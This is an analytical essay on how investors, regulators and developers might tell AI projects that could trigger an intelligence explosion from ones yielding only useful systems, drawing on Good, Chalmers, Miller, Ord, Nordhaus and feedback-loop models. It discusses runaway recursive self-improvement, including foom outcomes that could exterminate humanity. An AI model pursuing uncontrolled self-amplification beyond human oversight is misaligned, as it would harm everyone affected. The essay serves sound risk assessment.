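# Telling AI projects that could set off a Singularity from those that will yield only useful systems

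## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems help build better AI systems. No project has set one off yet. Some researchers think a project could do so soon, and others doubt that any ever will. Either way, most AI projects will yield useful systems or nothing much. People who fund, regulate or build AI therefore have reason to ask early whether a project could set off an intelligence explosion, though the answer is hard to see at that stage.

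Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of project apart. They open in the same month, with founders from large AI laboratories and a great deal of rented computing power. Both promise investors artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, and both deliver it. Alder's system drafts contracts and writes software, and Alder becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its engineers also use the system to build the next version, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the system's extra help never quite makes up for the extra difficulty. At Birch, the extra help more than makes up for the difficulty, so each version arrives sooner than the last and is a bigger improvement. After a year or so, Birch's systems are far beyond anything its staff could have designed.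 By then nobody can assume that next year's prices, laws or military balance will resemble this year's.

The two companies could have had identical business plans. They differ in how much one improvement helps later AI research compared with how quickly that research gets harder, and neither company could have measured this before it had a system. Real announcements are ambiguous in the same way. In *Our Seed Round*, the computer scientist Jeff Dean (2026) said the goal of his new company, Discovery Loop, was AI that can solve important problems in "machine learning, science and engineering". Success in science and engineering might produce an Alder, but a Birch would need success in machine learning, the field that produces AI itself.

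Birch's story ends in a Singularity, a change so fast and large that ordinary economic and political expectations no longer hold. A project has Singularity potential if it has a non-negligible chance of starting or completing an intelligence explosion. Alder's product is a sub-Singularity system, one that may be worth a fortune but leaves money, property and institutions working.

An investor has to tell an Alder from a Birch before any system exists. A regulator can wait a little longer, but has to decide which projects to watch before the training run that matters. Developers face the question again each time they hand more of their research to the system, and critics of all these decisions have less information than the people they criticise. Taking an Alder for a Birch is a false positive. The investor misses a good return, the regulator wastes scarce staff, the developer loses some months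 of lead over a rival, and the critic is not listened to the next time. Taking a Birch for an Alder is a false negative. The investor then owns part of a company whose success may make the holding meaningless. The developer has handed over the research without the precautions a Birch calls for, the regulator's rules come too late to change anything, and the critic has kept quiet about the one project that warranted alarm. Societies recover from false positives but may get no chance to recover from a false negative. However, a false positive is possible with nearly every project, and a false negative with very few, perhaps none.

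### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the intelligence explosion its name. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
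2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The outcome is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good left the fourth step to the reader, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied it in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed that machine, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, provided each machine actually does what it is capable of.

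Good argued that each machine would design a better one, but this leaves open how much better. If the first machine-designed machine gains 10 points on some scale of capability, its successor 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each machine improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion requires something like what Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, that a given increase in the designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as the open problem and asked whether an AI can get sustained returns from reinvesting its cognitive gains in further gains. He also sketched the case in which it cannot, an "intelligence fizzle", where performance grows only with the logarithm of the effort and the series soon converges.

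Chalmers divided his version of the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least equal to human intelligence (equivalence), people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human (extension), and it will soon after that grow far beyond the human level (amplification). All three assume that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Alder and Birch both satisfy the equivalence premise, but only Birch satisfies the amplification premise. Alder might also satisfy the extension premise, with a system somewhat cleverer than anyone alive, and still be a sub-Singularity company.

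Good defined his machine as surpassing people in all intellectual activities, but the third step of the argument uses only one of them, designing AI. The argument would work nearly as well for a system that far surpassed people at designing AI and was mediocre at everything else. So a project does not have to aim at AGI to have Singularity potential.

Good did not regard the explosion as certain. Three years before the famous paragraph, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to it. Engineers would first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. For many times the money, they could then build the equivalent of a baby, educate it, explain to it how it was made and have it design a larger and far more economical successor. "Explosive" progress in science would follow, meaning progress far faster than any before. But he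 also wrote that people might have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and other work that takes a huge memory and modest intelligence. Such machines would transform research and trade, translate languages, and write music and poetry, most of it uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that machines would not be limited in this way, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. The date was badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt his sense of timing more than either scenario.

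### From self-improvement to Singularity

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts the main terms in causal order. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and a Singularity is the hypothesised end state.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next, with or without people in the process. The economist James Miller described the version without people in a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. In his scenario, an AI of about human level searches its own source code for a possible improvement, makes a copy of itself with that change, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If it is, the copy takes over and, being smarter, finds improvements that the original could not.

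AI companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some include any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that improves models fully autonomously, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The looser definition covers an established practice. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

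Alder does that as well, so recursive self-improvement alone cannot identify a Birch. Zhang and colleagues borrow a finer distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak self-improvement raises a system's performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the system's capacity to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form, partly because models that criticise and revise their own answers tend to stop getting better after a few rounds.

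Any step in this chain can occur without the next. Alder has the mechanism but not the process. The process could also occur without the end state. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay raised the possibility that some scientific problems are so intractable that even a very high-quality artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. In that case, machine intelligence could rise rapidly while medicine, for example, advanced slowly. Something that many people would call a Singularity could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy in which firms run software copies of human brains as workers. Hanson concluded that such an economy would double in size within months, even though his model contains no mind smarter than existing people.

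Chalmers found three senses of the word "Singularity" in use, which accounts for much of the confusion over it. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Hanson's phrase in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", fits this sense. Chalmers's core sense is Good's recursive process. The strict, mathematical sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity at a definite date. In Chalmers's example, a machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor does the equivalent work in one year, its own successor in six months, and so on, so an infinite number of generations would fit within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). As Chalmers said, physics rules this out as a literal forecast, though a process could stop well short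 of infinity and still go far beyond human capacity.

For someone judging a project, the useful meaning of "Singularity" is the failure of ordinary economic and political expectations, while "intelligence explosion" refers to the process. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who brought the term "Singularity" into wide use, insisted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intellect was its essence. Alder would contribute to what he said we would get without it, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

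### Miller's three outcomes

James Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), looked at the same fork from the position of a shareholder. He supposed that a firm's attempt to build AGI can end in three ways:

- **Unsuccessful.** The firm fails to create AGI, and its owners and investors lose by it.
- **Riches.** The firm creates AGI and makes its owners and investors enormously wealthy.
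- **Foom.** The firm creates AGI, and the event quickly destroys the value of money. An intelligence explosion might end scarcity, or leave a strange world with no use for money, or exterminate humanity.

"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very sudden intelligence explosion. Miller put paradise and extinction in the same category because shareholders would have nothing to spend in either case, and he was interested in how this affects investors' incentives.

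Investors already have methods, of varying quality, for telling "unsuccessful" from the other two outcomes by judging whether the team can build what it promises. These methods can't tell riches from foom, because the team succeeds in both cases. The problem is to know in advance that Alder is riches and Birch is foom. *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), the Bayesian Investor blog's review of the book in which Miller's chapter appeared, expresses doubt that small investors could do this. According to the review, very few of them understand a new software project well enough to distinguish "an AGI that goes foom and one that merely makes some people rich". They might not even believe an accurate report, because it would sound much like the reports from projects that had gone nowhere. A regulator with inspectors in the building, or the developer's own staff, would know more than these outsiders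 with small stakes, but how much more they could learn from what they saw is a separate question.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Hanson called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", especially the assumption that a single firm develops the entire system in one go and remakes the world before anyone can react. Miller granted in the interview that his analysis is worthless if one considers foom sufficiently unlikely. The objection weakens the definitions less than the analysis, because even someone who thinks foom very improbable needs to know what it would be in order to judge its probability.

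### Three contrasts that people confuse

Much misclassification of AI projects comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system is general or narrow, whether it is valuable or worthless, and whether each improvement helps produce the next. The answers often go together, but the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to another.

An AI could be fully general and still not be worth the cost of building. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, engineers build an AI on the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made, and human workers are cheaper.

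An AI product could contribute to self-amplification without being general. In 2024 the Japanese laboratory Sakana AI, with partners at Oxford and Cambridge, had a language model invent and write DiscoPOP, a new algorithm for preference optimisation, the stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. DiscoPOP does only that job, but the job is part of making the next model, so the algorithm goes straight back into AI research, whereas a general office assistant might never contribute to it. One contribution of this kind is far from enough to show that a loop amplifies.

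A high valuation is weak evidence that an AI project could set off a Singularity, since Good's "merely fantastically useful" machines earn a great deal without amplifying themselves. A project with no product or revenue may still have that potential, because self-amplification need not produce commercial value. The version of foom that exterminates humanity, for example, involves as much self-amplification as any outcome could but leaves shareholders with nothing.

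This question became a practical one in 2026. In September, OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing automated AI research, but denied that rapid recursive self-improvement was "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The same month, Anthropic described how its model Claude was helping to develop its own successor. Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reported that investors had put more than $3 billion in half a year into start-ups working on recursive self-improvement, some of which have no other purpose. It also reported that no company had yet got the full loop to run.

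## Deciding which outcome to test for

Two assessors can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it could cause a Singularity, because they have different outcomes in mind. "Ordinary expectations fail" tells them roughly what to worry about, but they can't check it. They need a criterion that events could show to be met or unmet, and four are in use:

- Money loses its value.
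- AI capability grows towards infinity at a definite date (a "vertical asymptote"), which is Chalmers's strict sense of "Singularity".
- Capability grows faster than exponentially, so that even its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but there is no asymptote.
- Years of progress at the old pace fit into months.

Miller's criterion, the value of money, is a poor warning sign because money might keep its value until the explosion was nearly over. Miller told Muehlhauser that he saw a significant chance of an AGI going from human level to orders of magnitude smarter "within a matter of days", which would leave nobody time to react. The other criteria describe how capability changes over time, which people can at least try to measure as it happens.

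### From an equation to a feedback loop

Several recent models of recursive self-improvement rest on one equation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that it blurs the difference between growth with an asymptote and growth that is merely faster than exponential. The equation is:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, capability rises in a straight line, and if r is negative, it rises more slowly. Values between 0 and 1 give growth faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and a value of 1 gives an exponential. Above 1, the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote. For example, if r is 2, k and the starting capability are both 1, and time is in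 years, then A = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and the asymptote is at one year.

In practice, a hyperbola could fit the early part of a process that later levels off, as an exponential often does.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord showed that this is a result of using a power of A. With a more general rule, dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of the times that all the small gains take:

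t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote at t*. If f(A) is A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so the curve never reaches an asymptote. Such cases are rare among continuous equations but become the norm once the model allows for the time a feedback loop takes.

Real loops run in steps, such as the training of each new model. Ord's comparison is a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the feedback raises the volume in jumps about a tenth of a second apart. In AI research a jump can take months. If Aₙ is the capability after n trips round the loop, then:

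Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability after any finite number of trips is finite, however strong the feedback. The rule f(A) = A², which produced an asymptote at one year in the continuous version, now produces only doubly exponential growth. To reach an asymptote, the loop would have to go round infinitely many times before some date. Whether it can do so depends on the generation time, Tₙ, which is how long the nth trip takes. Ord's theorem states that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

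1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition").
2. The gains in capability, added together, exceed every limit (the "boundlessness condition").

Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for narrowly missing the other. Ord illustrated this with two imaginary loops. In one, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year, say, and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its present value. Capability soon becomes too large to write down, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total, so there is no asymptote. In the other, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop satisfies both conditions, so it has an asymptote, but one about a hundred years away. After fifty years, the system has gained only about 69 times as much as on its first trip. An assessor who tested for an asymptote would flag the second loop but not the first.

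### Solomonoff's example, with and without a limit

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) was one of the first to put numbers on such a loop. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. He reasoned that if AI added an artificial research community as large as the human one, the doubling time would fall to two years, and cheaper computers would then make a still larger community affordable. In his main case, the machines needed to match the human community cost $100 million and people spend $10 million a year on them. His equations then reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years.

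Ord gives a simpler version in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each doubling lets the AI finish the next in half the time. As in Chalmers's example, the times add up to four years, and both conditions of the theorem hold.

Now suppose that no trip can take less than three months. That is about how long developers need to train a leading model, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. For the first three and three-quarter years, the limit makes no difference:

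| Years from the start | Speed with no limit | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 | 8× | 8× |
| 3.75 | 16× | 16× |
| 4 | infinite | 32× |
| 5 | – | 512× |
| 6 | – | 8,192× |

With the limit, speed settles into four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. This is an ordinary exponential with no asymptote. At the starting pace of one doubling every two years, the same gain would have taken eight years. That much progress each year could overturn an economy if the faster computers could do enough of its work.

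Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but such fast loops soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. Better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue as a very fast exponential once the loop can't get shorter, and level off as capability nears some ceiling.

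### Why the curve's shape makes a poor test

If the asymptote is the wrong thing to test for, an assessor might look for faster-than-exponential growth instead. Suppose a measure of capability rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year. Growth like this has no asymptote, but most regulators would still be concerned about it.

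A developer could make acceleration appear or disappear by changing the scale used to measure progress. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved roughly in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

An asymptote remains under most changes of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without much changing. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's reliability on some set of tasks reaches 100 per cent. A finite series of measurements also cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote unless the assessor already knows the form of the equation, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth earlier.

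Measuring how many years' worth of progress happen in one calendar year avoids much of this difficulty. If AI made research ten times faster and kept it at that speed, the curve would have the same shape as before, but society would get a decade of progress every year. Ord points out that this alone would bring many of the dangers. Solomonoff made the same point earlier by listing relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, and asking readers to imagine that they all arrived in a single year.

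*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains more specifically why speed matters, using a thought experiment that squeezes the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People, elections, courts and treaty negotiations would not speed up to match. The effect would resemble a century of normal technological change during which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Ordinary expectations would fail because nobody would have time to revise them.

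This criterion also has a weakness, because an assessor has to estimate how fast people would have progressed without AI and decide how much compression is too much. Both judgments are open to dispute, but they concern the outcome that people fear.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

An assessor also has to decide how much of the world the loop may run through. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods from which developers build AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more of them. The authors expect AI to automate the loops in that order, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones start, so they describe three explosions of increasing breadth:

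| | Software | AI-technology | Full-stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops that must run | Software | Software and chip technology | All three |
| Work that AI must take over | AI research | Also research at chip companies | Also all labour in building and running chip factories |
| Slowest step | Training a model (months) | Printing a new stock of chips (many months) | Building factories (years) |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
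| Room to grow before physical limits | 10¹²-fold | 10¹⁸-fold | 10²³-fold |

The last row refers to effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. The authors call all these numbers very rough. The probabilities depend on estimates of what extra research effort yields and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

A broader explosion is more likely to accelerate, but it takes longer to get going and requires more from a project. A single company could start a software explosion with the chips it already has, if its systems could do the work of its researchers. For an AI-technology explosion, the company would need chip designers and factories in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt what its systems invent. No ordinary AI project could run a full-stack explosion alone, because it would also need mines,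 power stations and builders.

A correct verdict on one project can therefore still mislead. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. Instead, a full-stack explosion begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In that scenario, an assessor could correctly call every software company an Alder and wrongly conclude that no Singularity was coming.

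The same authors think an explosion within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, because training takes months and computing power is limited. Someone who tests only for Miller's explosion in days would miss all three of the explosions they describe.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

A sixteen-fold increase in computing speed doesn't automatically produce similar growth in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, without a lasting acceleration in economic growth. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and if information can't replace these, they limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

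In Nordhaus's model, long-run growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between information capital (computers, software and the like) and labour is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their money on the input that is improving fastest, and growth speeds up without limit. If it is below 1, cheaper computing eventually makes no difference to growth. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

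Nordhaus counted the Singularity as reached when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, enough to double it in under four years. He then derived six signs that should appear as an economy approaches this point, and looked for them in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, last updated on 1 July 2026, uses 12 indicators, three of which are his tests. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets a higher bar for "explosive growth", at 30 per cent a year for the whole world.

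| Expected sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive, but about 100 years to go | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, as the ratio could also fall |
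| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years to go | Mild to strong evidence |
| Unmeasured gains show up as productivity outside information technology | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity is not near. His estimates of how long it would take to arrive are the weakest part of the case, because he extended recent trends at a steady rate, whereas a Singularity would consist of those trends speeding up. The Stanford researchers also gave a reason to discount one of his negative results. In an economy that grows by accumulating capital, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall.

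Of the 12 Stanford indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the two strong results need care because both are shares that have been rising gradually for years. The method compares each series with its 2010 level, so the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence.

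Timing is the bigger problem for sorting projects. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the American economy had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025 at 57 per cent based on output per hour, and 21 per cent based on a measure that also accounts for the capital workers use. These figures came out in late May 2026, almost five months after the period they describe. A loop with a three-month generation time would have completed another generation by then. When the Fed's economists reran their model with data only up to 1997, they could not confidently identify the productivity boom of the 1990s, although it was already under way.

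Statisticians also revise the data. In February 2026 the US government cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Fewer workers had produced the output, so productivity looked higher. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson put its growth at about 2.7 per cent for the year, nearly double the recent average, and said the take-off was visible. But in July the tracker run by the Stanford lab he directs still rated labour productivity growth as neutral.

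Even timely, exact figures would not solve the problem. National accounts don't show which company caused a change, and a successful Alder would also raise productivity and capital's share of income. The economy could therefore show several of Nordhaus's signs without any loop amplifying. At Birch, the decisive months could pass before its systems had affected the rest of the economy.

### Matching the criterion to the user

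Investors should ask whether owning the company will still be worth something, which is Miller's criterion. This is a separate question from whether growth will be explosive. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. Shareholders would gain unprecedented wealth, so by Miller's criterion this outcome is the opposite of foom.

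Compression is the better criterion for regulators because their procedures take a fixed amount of time. An agency that needs a year to write a rule can ask how many years of AI progress will happen meanwhile. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would give regulators an early sign of compression. Critics can use the same criterion, because a company that truthfully denies its progress is heading for infinity may still be about to make a decade of progress in a year.

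Developers can watch for acceleration, since they alone see how long each generation takes and how much it gains. They should choose the scale for measuring those gains before the results come in. Acceleration is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't establish that a project could set off a Singularity. Davidson and colleagues describe a software explosion that runs out after a thousandfold gain in effective computing power, which they equate with one step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Such a project would pass the test of faster-than-exponential growth and could still leave money, property and institutions working.

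Suppose, finally, that Birch follows the right-hand column of Solomonoff's table, and its generation time stops falling at three months. A mathematician would find no asymptote. A developer would find no acceleration from the fourth year on, only a steady 16-fold gain each year. An investor could classify the outcome as riches, because Birch's shares might be worth more than those of any company in history. The regulator would have to deal with eight years of progress every year, and would be right to treat Birch as a project with Singularity potential.

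## Testing whether AI's help with AI research feeds on itself

A regulator who waits until a project is making eight years of progress in one year has waited too long. To foresee that acceleration, an assessor has to examine the feedback loop that would cause it by asking how much each improvement in AI helps the research that produces the next one.

The test should measure how much a system's research improves the next version, which depends on the company and the state of the research as well as on the system. Good asked instead how intelligent the system is, which is not enough to settle the matter. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, own identical systems, each about as good at AI research as the best people in the field. At Alder, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and most of what the system proposes fails in testing. Birch has just found a new way of training models,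 with many obvious refinements still to try, and most of what its system proposes goes into the next version. Both systems would get the same score on any test of intelligence, but only Birch's would keep speeding up its own development.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky called this rate the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He introduced the idea with the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is 0.75, one neutron leads to an average of 0.75 neutrons, then 0.56, and so on, and the chain dies out after about four neutrons in all. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it.

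Fermi's team raised k by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile a little at a time. After each step but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last step it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then k was 1.0006. Someone watching only the counter would at first have seen another rise like the others. Fermi knew this one would not level off, because he understood the physics well enough to calculate k.

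The neutron count climbed slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, and k was above 1 only with those late neutrons included. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky didn't offer the pile as evidence about AI. Nobody understands thinking machines as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so researchers have to estimate an AI project's k from the record of past research instead of calculating it from first principles.

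### Doublings of software per doubling of effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson proposed a way to do so in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined a research staff that consists entirely of AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In their simplest example, there is one AI at the start, each AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can then run two AIs. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

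| | Fizzle | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AIs at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes longer. In the explosion, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so the doublings speed up. Taken literally, the process would reach infinity after eight months, though any minimum generation time would prevent that.

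Eth and Davidson summarise the balance with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (This is not the exponent r in Ord's equation, but 1 is the dividing line for both.) Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even when r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

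We can estimate r from the record of human research. The research group Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, it estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Davidson had earlier found an r of about 7 for computer hardware.

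Eth and Davidson then made three adjustments. They thought r might be up to twice as high because some improvements, such as better fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They allowed for up to another doubling because efficiency figures miss new capabilities, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power had been growing in all these fields, so for a fixed stock of chips they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. Each adjustment is a judgment, and each is bigger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold of 1. The final range runs from about half the threshold to about twice it, so it leaves open whether the software loop would feed on itself.

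### Burtsev's reproduction number

An r above 1 tells an assessor what would happen if AI did all the research, but today's projects still depend on people. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, modelled a loop that can include human researchers. He measures AI capability, x, by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so when x rises by 1, the cost falls by a factor of about 2.7. The loop then has four properties:

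- a, the recursive gain, is how much a rise in x would add to later research productivity if nothing got lost on the way. If a is 3, a rise of 0.01 in x could make research about 3 per cent more productive.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, is the share of that potential gain that survives testing and integration and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma), the frontier hardening, is how fast research gets harder as x rises. If σ is 1.2, a rise of 0.01 in x makes further research about 1.2 per cent less productive.
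- τ (tau), the delay, is how long an improvement takes to come back as better research. It is the loop's generation time.

Operational closure is different from autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. A laboratory where people quickly check and adopt the AI's proposals can have a high χ, while a fully automated laboratory has a low χ if most of its proposals fail evaluation. χ can also fall as the number of proposals rises, for instance because human reviewers can't keep up.

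Burtsev's recursive reproduction number compares the gain that gets through with the hardening:

R = χa / σ

This number works like the reproduction number of an infection, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and below 1 its effects die away. The formula does not include intelligence itself. A more intelligent system may have a higher a, but it may also have used up the easy discoveries and so face a higher σ.

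### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

A project with a = 3, χ = 0.3 and σ = 1.2 has an R of 0.3 × 3 / 1.2, or 0.75. If the company then automates its testing so that half of the potential gain survives instead of 30 per cent, χ rises to 0.5 and R to 1.25. The loop now amplifies, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

To see what this would look like from outside, imagine an exact copy of the project that has had one lucky discovery and is slightly ahead. When R is below 1, the copy's lead shrinks, and when R is above 1, it grows. Near the threshold, its yearly growth rate, λ, is roughly:

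λ ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the rate at which x is rising. If v is 0.2 a year and τ is half a year, λ is 0.06 / 1.15, or about 0.05, so the lead grows by about 5 per cent a year and doubles in about 13 years. Before the company automated its testing, the lead would have been shrinking by about 5 per cent a year. A year or two of test results would not be enough for anyone to tell these two situations apart.

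The speed of progress alone is therefore not enough to establish whether there is amplification. Progress may be fast because a company has hired more researchers and bought more chips. This raises v, but v scales the gain and the hardening equally and drops out of R, so Alder could set a new record every month with an R of 0.75.

A higher v makes amplification visible sooner. With R at 1.25 and v at 2 a year instead of 0.2, the lead doubles in just under three years. But because of the delay, λ can't exceed ln(R)/τ however large v becomes, which in this example means a doubling about every year and a half. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the loop or raise R.

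In practice, spending can also affect amplification. Burtsev notes that more computing power could raise χ or a, or shorten the delay. For example, a company with more chips can test more of its AI's ideas. Heavy spending is therefore a reason to check how the money affects the feedback loop.

### How amplification ends

The hardening σ is unlikely to stay at 1.2. In his simulations, Burtsev assumed that any approach to AI has a limit and that research gets harder and harder as AI nears it. He put today's capability at 0 and the limit at 1, set σ to 2/(1 − x), and let χ climb from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability is about 0.11, peaks at about 1.06, and drops below 1 again at about 0.30, so the amplification lasts for less than a fifth of the distance to the limit.

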